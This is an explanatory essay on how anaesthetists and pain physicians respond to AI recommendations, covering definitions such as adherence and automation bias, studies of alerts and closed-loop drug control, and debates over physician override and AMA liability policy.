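# How Physicians Use AI Recommendations in Anaesthesia and Pain Medicine

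## What AI recommends in anaesthesia and pain care, and how clinicians' responses are measured

Anaesthesia keeps patients unconscious or numb, and stable, during surgery. Pain medicine treats pain after an operation or injury, and pain that has lasted for months. Physicians in both fields now use clinical decision support, meaning any software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice when they make a decision.

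Much of this software is simple. *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers forty studies of tools used around surgery, and many of those tools are rules written by people, such as a reminder to give an anti-sickness drug, a prompt to measure blood glucose, or a warning when a doctor orders a blood thinner for a patient with an epidural infusion running. Other tools learn patterns from the records or monitor signals of past patients. The newest are large language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions or draft plans in ordinary language. The term "AI recommendation" covers patient-specific advice from any of these kinds of software, whether it is an alert, a risk score with an implied action, or a proposed treatment.

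### One patient's path

An imaginary patient, a 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes, needs part of her bowel removed. Some weeks before the operation, she visits a preoperative clinic, where software can use her health record to estimate her chance of dying, of kidney injury or of an unplanned stay in intensive care. Some hospitals have built their own systems for this. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* (Rohatgi and Mathur, 2026) describes one called MySurgeryRisk, which automatically uses data from the record to predict eight major complications and death.

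A risk score can change a patient's care only when someone links it to a plan. *Precision perioperative AI* (Elmaleh, Guessous and Delvaux, 2026) lists actions that a high score might prompt: a fitness programme before surgery, treatment for anaemia, tighter control of blood sugar, a cardiologist's opinion, or a planned intensive care bed.

She also needs an anaesthetic. The main options are general anaesthesia, regional anaesthesia (a spinal, an epidural or a nerve block, which numbs part of the body) and a combination of the two. In *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesiology*, Duarte-Medrano, Nuño-Lámbarri and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT a short standard description of each patient and asked it to recommend one of these, with a brief reason.

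On the day of surgery, the anaesthetist places a thin catheter in an artery at her wrist to measure her blood pressure continuously. The anaesthetist watches her mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat. Hypotension during surgery is usually defined as a value below 65 mmHg. Software can analyse the shape of the pressure wave and warn of a fall before it happens. One commercial score, the Hypotension Prediction Index, runs from 0 to 100 and sets off an alarm above 85. The anaesthetist then has to decide how to respond, and might give fluid, lighten the anaesthetic or start a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. Researchers have also trained models on past operations to advise on the vasopressor dose.

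*The impact of regional block presence on large language model–based postoperative analgesia* (2026) examines language models that recommend pain relief after abdominal surgery. A good plan depends on whether the patient already has a working nerve block. Other software predicts how much pain a patient will have. *Digital health technologies and artificial intelligence for shared decision making* (2026) describes a framework for discussing predicted pain scores, opioid risk estimates and drug suggestions in a structured conversation between clinician and patient.

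Suppose that three months later she still has pain around the scar and still takes an opioid. Her surgeon refers her to a pain clinic, where the prescriber may see an opioid risk score, which estimates her risk of overdose or other harm from the drug. Such scores can draw on the dispensing history in prescription-monitoring databases, where the signals include overlapping prescriptions and the use of several prescribers or pharmacies, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* (2026). A related prompt might suggest sending her home with naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. *Artificial Intelligence and Connected Technologies in Chronic Pain Management* (2026) describes other tools that forecast how a patient's pain will progress and whether a treatment is likely to fail.

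### Information, prediction, recommendation, action

Physicians have to do very different things with these outputs. One way to sort the outputs starts from a model by Parasuraman and colleagues, which *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026) applies to checking patients' drug lists. The model divides decision-making into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), any of which a machine can take over. Outputs in anaesthesia and pain care fit fairly naturally into four kinds based on this model.

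Information describes the patient's current state, as when software outlines a nerve on an ultrasound screen or shows an abnormal laboratory value in red. *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* gives the red laboratory value as an example of a passive system. A prediction estimates what may happen to the patient, such as the chance of kidney injury or a coming fall in blood pressure. Only a recommendation specifies an action, such as using a spinal anaesthetic, starting a vasopressor or prescribing naloxone.

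With automatic action, the software carries out the decision itself. Cole, Cannesson and Warner (2025) describe such a "closed loop" in *The Future of Anesthesia*. Electrodes on the head pick up the brain's electrical activity, and an algorithm compares the signal with a target zone and raises or lowers the dose of propofol, the anaesthetic drug, to keep the patient inside that zone. (Cannesson consults for and receives royalties from Edwards Lifesciences, the company behind the Hypotension Prediction Index.) *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (2026) distinguishes a closed loop, in which the algorithm makes the changes and an anaesthetist supervises, from an open loop, in which the clinician makes every change. Because a closed loop gives no advice to accept or refuse, the anaesthetist decides only whether to leave the system running or take over.

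Predictions, recommendations and automatic actions can be hard to separate, especially with alarms. A hypotension warning is a prediction, but it becomes a recommendation when a protocol calls for the anaesthetist to treat the patient whenever the alarm sounds. If the warning is connected to a pump, it becomes an automatic action. The underlying model is the same in all three cases. Elmaleh and colleagues propose that hospitals introduce a new system in stages, running it silently at first, then letting it advise, and only later letting it act under supervision.

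In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on which decision support software counts as a medical device and therefore falls under its oversight. Software that offers a clinician a list of options, even a ranked one, can fall outside that oversight. Software that gives a specific output or directive generally cannot, although the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets all the other criteria. An alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is regulated even if it names no treatment. Any program that analyses a continuous signal such as a heart tracing is also a device, whatever it advises, and by the same reasoning so is one that reads an arterial pressure wave.

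### Seconds in theatre, months in the pain clinic

What a physician can do with advice depends heavily on how much time they have to consider it. Elmaleh and colleagues call software "real-time" if its output arrives early enough for someone to prevent harm, which means seconds to a few minutes in the operating room and updates every 5 to 60 minutes on a ward.

The anaesthetist is usually busy during those seconds. In the trial reported in *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, the monitor refreshed its values every 20 seconds, and it is one of several devices in the room that can sound an alarm. *Anesthesiology Control Tower—Feasibility Assessment to Support Translation (ACTFAST)* reports as many as one alarm every three minutes, and more at the start and end of anaesthesia. Most seem irrelevant, but a few need immediate action. False warnings are also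 most likely at the start and end. Blood pressure commonly drops as the anaesthetic takes effect, and every anaesthetist expects this, but software that has no information about the phase of the operation may still raise an alarm.

*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (2026) also reports that clinicians working by hand typically take more than two minutes to adjust the vasopressor after blood pressure falls too low. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (2025) describes a system that gives fluid and vasopressors automatically. Its developers already use a device that delivers anaesthetic drugs automatically, and they built the new system partly because an anaesthetist who is ventilating a patient through a face mask needs both hands to do so and cannot respond to low pressure.

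Rohatgi and Mathur note that time in theatre must go to treating the patient, which leaves few minutes to weigh the accuracy or assumptions of an AI output. Human checking, the usual safeguard, is therefore weakest where the stakes are most immediate. In practice, the anaesthetist has to decide how far to trust a given alarm before the operation begins.

Pain care mostly runs on another clock. The prescriber who sees a worrying opioid risk score can open the dispensing history, ask the patient about it, telephone the previous doctor and revise the plan at the next visit. The outcomes are slow too: the measures that *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* proposes include whether patients are still in treatment after 28, 90 and 180 days. The price of that slowness is poor feedback. An anaesthetist knows within minutes whether the pressure fell, but a pain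 physician who declines a warning may never hear what became of the patient. (Even the anaesthetist's feedback has a hole in it, because after treating on a warning nobody can tell whether the pressure would have fallen anyway.)

The FDA's rules account for this difference in pace, and two of the agency's paired examples come from these fields. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a care pathway for a clinician to review, but it oversees such software as a device when the patients have acute back pain after an injury and may need immediate intervention. Similarly, it does not intend to regulate a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant for use in planning, but it does oversee one that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation. The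 agency reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

Pain care sometimes requires quick decisions too. Ward staff have to treat pain promptly on the first night after surgery, and they have very little time to act if an opioid dose suppresses breathing.

### What it means to follow advice

Researchers use a few terms to describe how clinicians respond to software, and studies that sound alike often measure different things. The examples in the table are invented.

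| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A clinician sees a recommendation and knowingly does something else, or nothing | A hypotension alarm sounds while a colleague is drawing blood from the arterial line; the anaesthetist sees why and gives no drug |
| Adherence | The share of delivered recommendations that clinicians follow with the recommended action | Prescribers act on 8 of 20 prompts to supply naloxone, so adherence is 40% |
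| Concordance | Agreement between what software would have advised and what clinicians did without seeing the advice | A model reading last year's records picks a spinal for a hip operation, and the anaesthetist had used one |
| Alert fatigue | Declining response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action | After a morning of pointless pop-ups, a pain physician closes a warning about an opioid and a sedative without reading it |
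| Automation bias | Accepting wrong advice from a machine that one would have rejected unaided | A trainee gives a vasopressor on the software's advice and skips the usual check, which would have shown that the pressure sensor was set too high and reading low |

Adherence and concordance are the two measures most easily confused. Duarte-Medrano and colleagues measured concordance by running the model on old cases, so it did not influence care, and disagreements between the model and the anaesthetist were not overrides. The model also lacked information that the anaesthetist may have had, since the data did not include the patient's preference, the hospital's resources or whether a nerve block was anatomically feasible. High concordance shows that the software's recommendations resemble current practice, but not that clinicians would or should follow them.

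Researchers disagree about what causes alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition in which a physician gradually becomes desensitised to one type of alert through repeated exposure. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish this from cognitive overload, in which a clinician has too much information and too little time or attention to pick out what matters. A hospital might address desensitisation by changing how an old alert looks or by retiring it, whereas overload calls for fewer useless alerts and simpler work.

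According to the FDA, automation bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because they received no prompt. Alert records do not capture the second error, because there was no alert. To show the first, a researcher has to know both that the advice was wrong and what the clinician would have done without it. This information is seldom available in routine hospital data.

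The most common figure, the share of recommendations that clinicians did not follow, is hard to interpret because it can combine different responses. In the earlier example of the woman on the operating table, the software might advise a vasopressor and the record might show none in the next few minutes. The anaesthetist may not have noticed the message, may have already dealt with the problem by turning down the anaesthetic a moment earlier, may have looked at the patient and judged the advice wrong, or may have agreed with it but had no free hand. All four can be recorded the same way, although only deciding that the advice was wrong is clearly an override in the strict sense.

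Most logs record different responses to a recommendation as if they were the same. In the primary care clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, where the alerts were rule-based, a reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it highlighted, so a doctor who opened the orders and closed them again was counted as accepting. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026) uses a similar measure, coding a response as 1 if the alert led to a step such as opening a set of orders, placing an order or documenting a diagnosis, and as 0 otherwise. A physician who put the alert off until later in the visit and one who thought it was wrong would both be coded 0.

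Some researchers get better answers by judging whether each override was appropriate, and *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews their work. This takes more labour, because they generally have to open the patient's record and reconstruct what the clinician knew. Ancker's team wanted to review alerts by hand to separate the useful from the useless, but could not because there were more than a million. An adherence figure taken from a log counts clicks or orders, so researchers need another source to learn the reasons behind them.

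### Three views

Physicians and researchers disagree about how far clinicians should follow AI recommendations. One view, close to that of Cole and colleagues, is that clinicians should follow them more often, because software can predict a problem while a busy human is still reacting to the last one. Another is that physicians must stay free to decline them, since they have information about the patient that the software lacks, and Rohatgi and Mathur accordingly want human judgment to remain paramount. The most demanding view is that clinicians should withhold trust until trials show that patients benefit. Elmaleh and colleagues provide the basis for this view by asking that these systems face the same rigour as drugs.

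Some of the disagreement is about facts, namely how often clinicians now follow AI advice, whether patients do better when clinicians follow it, and whether physicians judge better with it than without it. The rest is about whether pain care, which is slower work, calls for a different answer from the operating room, and what consequences a physician faces for overriding a recommendation that later proves correct.

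## The case for following AI recommendations more often

During an operation, an anaesthetist has to follow the patient's blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen level and depth of anaesthesia, the ventilator, the running total of fluids and drugs, and what the surgeon is doing. The anaesthetist also has to take account of laboratory results and a medical history that someone may have read hours earlier. Those who want clinicians to follow software more often argue that no one can attend to all of this at once, whereas software can check every reading against every rule as reliably in the sixth hour as in the first. On this view, if the software flags something the anaesthetist missed, the sensible default would be to act on it.

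### Watching everything at once

AlertWatch, an operating room display, is an attempt to build that kind of vigilance. Tremper, Mace and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care*. The display pulls live data from the monitors, the anaesthesia record, the laboratory and the patient's history, and shows the patient's organs in green, yellow or red for normal, marginal or abnormal readings. An orange outline marks an existing disease or risk factor, and dozens of text alerts can also appear. The designers took the idea from the main flight display in a modern cockpit.

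Sachin Kheterpal and colleagues at the University of Michigan looked for an effect in six years of hospital records, covering 26,769 adults with advanced disease who had operations of an hour or more and stayed in hospital for at least two days. According to HealthDay's *Intra-op decision support system improves process measures* (2018), the team compared three groups: 7,954 patients whose anaesthetists used the display for at least 75% of the case, 10,933 "parallel controls" whose anaesthetists used it less, and 7,882 patients treated before the hospital had the system. The team adjusted the comparison with propensity scores, a method that matches or weights patients by their likelihood of being in one group or the other, based on their recorded characteristics.

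The clearest change was in ventilation. Very large breaths from a ventilator can injure the lungs, and 28% of the AlertWatch group received breaths above 10 ml per kilogram, compared with 37% of the parallel controls. The AlertWatch group also received about 5% less intravenous fluid. The median time in hypotension was one minute in both groups, but the difference in hypotension time between them was still statistically significant, as tiny differences often are in samples this large. Hospital charges were about $3,600 lower per stay in the AlertWatch group.

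Patients did not do measurably better. Cai and colleagues list the study's adjusted odds ratio for death within 30 days as 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval (0.69 to 1.06) that includes no effect, and the results for kidney injury were similar. They also list an apparent reduction in heart muscle injury (odds ratio 0.68), although Kheterpal's team concluded that the system had not improved clinical outcomes. That reduction comes from an analysis that combined all three groups, including patients treated before AlertWatch arrived, so it may reflect other improvements at the hospital over those six years.

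Nobody assigned anaesthetists to use the display, either. Someone who keeps it open for most of a case may be a more careful anaesthetist to begin with, and adjusting for patients' characteristics does not remove that difference. Three critics, Patel, Sarraf and Tsai, wrote to the journal asking how one or two extra minutes of low pressure could injure the heart or kidneys, when intensive care units often respond more slowly than that. Kheterpal and Tremper (2018), in *In Reply*, answered that a larger sample might have revealed a difference in infrequent outcomes such as more severe kidney injury. The health record had also failed to capture others consistently, among them lung complications and delirium. They agreed that the field needed studies across several hospitals. (Tremper founded the company that makes AlertWatch and holds equity in it.)

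A well-designed display seems to have slightly improved a few habits, which gives the argument from attention some limited support. One response is to assign the monitoring to someone less busy. *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System* describes a room away from the operating theatres where at least two clinicians follow operations on a modified version of AlertWatch, with machine-learning forecasts for individual patients.

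### Reminders of agreed care

The argument is stronger where clinicians already agree on what to do but sometimes forget to do it. The Smart Anesthesia Manager, built at the University of Washington, addresses such lapses. Every few minutes, it checks the electronic anaesthesia record against a set of rules and messages the anaesthetist if something is missing. *Environmental impact of anesthetic gases* notes that the system ranks its messages and sends only three, to limit alert fatigue.

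One purpose of the system's prompts was to get epidural infusions started on time, since a late start can leave patients waking up in pain. Shah and colleagues (2019) followed 1,847 surgical patients in a non-randomised cohort study, and Cai and colleagues report that adherence was 85% with the prompts and 59% without them. These percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.9, but the reported ratio is 2.78, which suggests that the analysis attributed part of the rise to other factors. Opioid use after surgery, a rough guide to how well the epidurals were working, was 34 mg with the prompts and 62 mg without them, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.38).

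Better evidence that prompts cause the change comes from a hospital that temporarily lost them. Li and colleagues (2020) studied 3,706 patients at Vanderbilt, where pop-ups reminded anaesthetists to measure blood glucose in patients at risk. The pop-ups stopped while the hospital replaced one version of the software with another. The share of patients who arrived in the recovery room with high blood sugar rose from 5.2% to 10.4% during the gap, then fell to 7.2% when the new version came in. The share with dangerously low blood sugar, a risk of treating more people with insulin, stayed a little over 1% throughout. A general trend at the hospital would not readily explain why high blood sugar became more common when the pop-ups stopped and less common when they returned.

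Cai and colleagues were able to pool seven studies, covering 97,233 patients, and found that decision support roughly tripled the odds of following a guideline (odds ratio 3.24). The effect varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one system. Results were much more consistent across three studies of medication errors, where the odds of an error with the software were about a third of the odds without it.

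Reminding clinicians to follow guidelines can improve patient outcomes as well as adherence. In the Netherlands, Kooij and colleagues found that reminders raised adherence to guidelines on preventing nausea after surgery from 39% to 79%. In a later study, the share of patients with nausea or vomiting fell from 27% to 23%. Gruss and colleagues (2023) studied 57,401 patients in the United States and emailed each clinician the recommended number of anti-sickness measures before a case. Adherence rose by 5.5 percentage points and staff gave fewer rescue drugs for nausea in the recovery room, but nausea there did not fall.

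These are good results, and a physician who routinely dismisses such reminders would need a reason. But almost all of them concern simple rules, for which a professional body or hospital department had already decided the right action. A model that has learned from past patients to suggest a vasopressor dose is not following a guideline. Its advice may be better or worse than a guideline's, and high adherence to glucose reminders is little evidence either way.

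### The human check as the weak point

An opinion piece published in JAMA in August 2026 goes much further. It predicts that by 2030 AI will probably be ready to do some, perhaps many, of the cognitive tasks in medicine on its own, and that asking physicians to check its work is likely to make the results worse. The lead author is Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House adviser. His co-authors are Abe Baker-Butler, a research assistant, and Neal and Vinod Khosla.

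Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence behind a viewpoint on physicians' use of AI. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but that the pair did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The viewpoint offers two explanations. People, especially highly trained experts, tend to override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to correct it, as seems to have happened to some endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

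An anaesthetist who catches most of the software's errors can still make treatment worse overall by overriding too much good advice. In a hypothetical example, software gives the right advice in 90 cases out of 100, and an anaesthetist overrides it in 15. Six of these overrides correct some of the ten errors, but the other nine replace good advice with bad. Patients then get the right treatment in 87 cases, three fewer than if the anaesthetist had followed every recommendation. If the anaesthetist had corrected the same six errors with only eight overrides, the total would have been 94. The result depends on how well clinicians choose which recommendations to override, and they have to choose better as the software improves because there are fewer errors to find.

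The viewpoint cites mostly diagnostic studies for the claim that AI is already ahead. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a separate study of 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's system was correct about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which put them at a severe disadvantage. A 2023 randomised trial of insulin dosing in type 2 diabetes is closer to anaesthesia because it involved real patients and adjusting a drug against a measured response. When a voice-based AI adjusted the dose, patients reached the right one in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

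The commercial interests are large. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early backer of OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile column in The Medical Republic, reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The column also complains that some outlets presented an opinion piece as new research. These interests are a reason to look at which studies the authors chose, though they don't make those studies wrong.

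The American Medical Association (AMA) immediately disagreed, mainly about the role of doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine and that physicians must stay in the loop. Whyte also wrote that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, "but medicine is not a collection of tasks." That reply does not refute the central claim, since a patient might reasonably want the better diagnosis from the machine and human contact from the doctor.

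The more serious objection, which the viewpoint concedes, is that most of its evidence comes from simulated encounters rather than the care of real patients, as Medical Economics reports. The viewpoint also accepts that a few recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better, and that much cognitive work is tied to physical procedures that robots cannot yet perform alone, which are common in anaesthesia. However, most of the studies did not test reasoning models, the stronger kind that arrived in late 2024, so the cited results may understate what current systems can do. The viewpoint's claims about choosing treatments and managing chronic disease are closer to the work of a pain clinic than to that of an operating theatre.

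### Letting the controller act

In theatre, the closed loop, in which software adjusts the drug itself, comes closest to removing the human step. A propofol loop usually works from the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from the electrode signal. Lower numbers mean deeper anaesthesia. The anaesthetist sets a target, say 50. The software, called the controller, subtracts the target from the reading to get an error, converts the error into a new infusion rate and sends that rate to the pump. The index changes as the drug reaches the brain, and the controller repeats these steps with the next reading.

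A common way to turn the error into a rate is proportional-integral-derivative control:

change in rate = *K*p × *e* + *K*i × (sum of past *e*) + *K*d × (speed at which *e* is changing)

Here *e* is the error, and the three *K*s are constants that the designers tune. If the index reads 60 against a target of 50, the first term raises the infusion rate in proportion to the gap of 10. If the index then settles at 53, the first term becomes small, but the second keeps growing until the gap closes. The third lowers the rate when the index is already falling fast, because propofol takes time to act and a controller that did not account for the delay would keep adding drug and overshoot. Other designs use a different method, such as the controller that Mendez and colleagues (2018) built from experts' rules of thumb.

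Randomised trials have found that these closed-loop systems hold a target better than people do. In a trial by Zaouter and colleagues (2017), summarised by Cai and colleagues, 150 patients had orthopaedic surgery under propofol sedation. The automated system kept the bispectral index within 10% of its target for 49% of the time, compared with 26% when clinicians adjusted the drug by hand. Joosten and colleagues (2021) randomised 38 patients having abdominal or orthopaedic surgery. In one group, a closed loop gave the vasopressor while separate software advised on fluids. Those patients had low blood pressure for 1.2% of the operation, compared with 21.5% for patients given ordinary care, and also spent less time with high blood pressure.

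A difference that large is hard to achieve with advice. It probably arises because the controller constantly makes small corrections, while a busy anaesthetist makes larger ones when there is a free moment. Supporters therefore see closed loops as the solution to the adherence problem, since the pump adjusts without anyone having to read a prompt, agree with it and have a hand free to act on it.

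Automated control still requires the anaesthetist's judgment, because the anaesthetist chooses the target and the controller will hold a bad target as steadily as a good one. If a sensor slips, the controller will respond to the false reading until someone notices. The supervising clinician therefore has to be able to take over, so concern about lost skill is an argument against automation as well as for it. Cai and colleagues warn that clinicians who come to depend on software for a task may do the task less well when they move somewhere without the software.

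### What the case still has to show

The case for following advice more often is already fairly good for reminders of agreed care. For learned predictions and treatment advice, its supporters have to show that clinicians' overrides do patients more harm than good in real theatres and clinics, and that meeting the target the advice sets makes patients healthier. The second point is in real doubt for blood pressure. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care* (Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London, 2022) points out that low pressure during surgery is associated with heart attacks, kidney injury and death, but that no one has established that it causes them. Sicker patients may be more likely to have both low pressure and these outcomes.

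It is hard to tell whether following software's advice helps patients from a trial that only gives clinicians the advice. McCormick and colleagues (2016) randomised 19,092 patients, and in one group the software alerted the anaesthetist when blood pressure and the bispectral index were both low. Within 90 days, 1.4% of that group had died, compared with 1.3% of the other. The alerts may have been useless, or anaesthetists may have ignored them, in which case the trial did not test the treatment they were meant to prompt.

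Closed-loop systems could break this deadlock because the software acts every time. In Joosten's trial, blood pressure was far steadier with the closed loop, and 42% of closed-loop patients had minor complications, against 58% of the others. The trial had only 38 patients, so the difference in complications could be due to chance. A similar trial with several thousand patients would show whether steadier pressure protects them. If it does, the case for following the software's advice would be much stronger.

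## The case for leaving physicians free to decline

Even if a large trial showed that steadier blood pressure protects patients, an anaesthetist could still have good reason to decline a particular blood pressure recommendation, because they may have information about the patient that the software lacks.

People can hold this view without being hostile to AI. *AMA: AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians in the American Medical Association's annual survey use AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, most commonly to summarise research and write notes. More than three-quarters think AI improves their ability to care for patients. Those who defend the freedom to decline see a recommendation as one piece of evidence, which someone who knows the patient has to weigh with the rest. The AMA's John Whyte expressed this idea in *AMA policies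 to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, asking for patients' care to be "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs."

### The clamp and the table

To repair an aneurysm in the aorta, a swollen stretch of the main artery from the heart, the surgeon clamps the aorta above the swelling, sews in a fabric tube and then removes the clamp. While the clamp is on, the heart pumps against it and blood pressure tends to run high. When the clamp comes off, blood rushes into the legs, where the vessels have opened wide for lack of oxygen, and the pressure can drop within seconds.

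Suppose the mean arterial pressure is 105 mmHg a few minutes before the surgeon plans to release the clamp. Software that receives only the pressure wave might advise a drug to lower the pressure, which would be sensible for many patients with that reading. The anaesthetist knows from the surgeon that the clamp is about to come off, so instead gives fluid and turns down anything that lowers the pressure. When the clamp comes off, the pressure falls to 58 and the software advises a vasopressor. The anaesthetist may well give some, but can also ask the surgeon to partly close the clamp again and release it more slowly. Drug recommendations do not include that option, which depends on the surgeon.

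A change of position can also make a low blood pressure reading hard to interpret. Fluid-filled tubing connects the arterial catheter to a sensor that has to sit level with the heart, and every 10 cm of error in its height shifts the reading by about 7.5 mmHg. If someone lowers the table by 15 cm and leaves the sensor on its pole, a true pressure of 72 appears as 61. The alarm sounds for a patient who is fine, and the remedy is to move the sensor. If the team instead tips the patient head-up, blood pools in the legs and the pressure may really fall, so the screen could show the same 61.

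The AMA also worries about outdated or incomplete data. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes its example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. In theatre, the software might use a haemoglobin result from seven in the morning, before the patient lost a litre of blood. The AMA adds that the physician may be unable to verify what went into the recommendation. That is a reason to let physicians refuse, but it also makes it harder to refuse well, because an anaesthetist who cannot see which result the software used cannot tell whether it was out of date.

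The value of bedside knowledge depends on when clinicians act on it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90 of 100 recommendations are right. In ten of the 100 cases, there is something that only the people in the room know, and the software is right in just four of those ten, compared with 86 of the other 90. An anaesthetist who overrides only those ten recommendations, and chooses correctly in nine, raises the total to 95. If the same anaesthetist also overrides 20 ordinary recommendations on a hunch, and is right in 14 where the software would have been right in 19, the total drops back to 90, the same as following every recommendation. Bedside knowledge therefore supports overrides based on a fact the anaesthetist can name, but gives much weaker support to overrides based on a hunch.

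This argument may also weaken as software receives more data. A hospital could send the table's height to the monitor, or give the anaesthetist a button to press before a clamp comes off. But someone would have to remember to press the button at one of the busiest moments of the operation.

### Weeks of pain against risk

Better data would not settle every disagreement, because some recommendations depend on what the patient wants. Suppose two people have the same slipped disc, causing pain in the back and down one leg. Surgery usually relieves the leg pain sooner, but many people who choose exercise, painkillers and time improve as much within a year or so. Suppose also that software correctly predicts that surgery would relieve either patient's pain eight weeks sooner, with a 4% chance of a serious complication, or half a percentage point of risk for each week of pain avoided.

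The first patient is a roofer with no sick pay, who would accept one percentage point of risk for each week saved. Surgery would save eight weeks, so the roofer would accept a risk of up to 8%. The actual risk is 4%, so surgery is the better choice. The second patient is a retired teacher who can live with the pain and looks after a husband with dementia. A complication would be a disaster at home, so the teacher would accept only a tenth of a percentage point per week, or 0.8% in all, which makes surgery the worse choice.

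Software that recommends surgery to both the roofer and the teacher has a built-in assumption about how much risk is worth taking to relieve a given amount of pain. A designer may have chosen that tradeoff, or it may reflect what past patients and their surgeons decided. Either way, nobody asked the roofer or the teacher how much risk they would accept. A physician who does ask can decline the recommendation for the teacher and still accept every number in the forecast.

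TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a framework that the AMA published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026. Under it, physicians remain responsible for decisions that fit patients' goals, circumstances and preferences.

The argument from values supports the patient's freedom, though, and supports the physician's only to the extent that the physician finds out what the patient wants. A surgeon who likes operating may assume that the teacher has the roofer's priorities. A language model can also ask about sick pay and the husband at home, and it has no other patients waiting. The argument is a good reason not to act on a recommendation that nobody has checked against the patient's wishes. Whether a physician is the best person to do the checking is a separate, empirical question.

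Physicians need some freedom to respect the wishes of patients who do not want AI used in their care. The Pew Research Center polled more than 3,400 American adults in June 2026, and CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that 60% were uncomfortable with doctors using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. More than half were open to AI analysing scans and test results if a professional supervised. The poll covered the general public, so people in severe pain or about to have surgery may answer differently, and discomfort with AI is not evidence that patients do better without it. Many patients cannot raise the matter themselves, since 46% of those polled did not know whether AI had ever been used in their care.

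### The AMA's policy of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, voted to seek laws protecting physicians from liability for declining to use an AI tool or rejecting its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

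Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants federal and state laws to protect physicians when a tool they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA would require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, health system, insurer or technology vendor requires the use of a product that causes a harmful error, the AMA wants that organisation to bear the responsibility.

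The AMA adopted a related policy at its annual meeting in June, after the Texas Medical Association asked its delegation to propose a resolution. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the policy would require AI tools to fit into a physician-led team and work "at the direction of the treating physician." Another AMA press release has a blunter title, *AMA: Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*.

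The AMA's position is advocacy on behalf of physicians, who have a great deal to lose on this question, and it binds no court, hospital or vendor. The AMA's 2023 principles on AI already sought to limit physicians' liability for using the technology, as Imaging Technology News reported. Protection for refusing AI advice goes further. Liability evidently matters to the AMA's members, since physicians in the 2026 survey ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would make them trust AI more.

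The AMA's demand about mandates follows from the reasonable principle that whoever controls a decision should answer for it. If a hospital orders its anaesthetists to treat every hypotension alarm, the hospital has made the decision. But the same principle creates a problem for the AMA elsewhere, because a physician who directs the tool and may refuse its advice has control, and so would seem to be responsible for the result. Software companies can use that reasoning too. In one Alabama case, a developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. The AMA's best answer is its point about unverifiable inputs, because a physician who can refuse the advice but cannot inspect its basis has only partial control.

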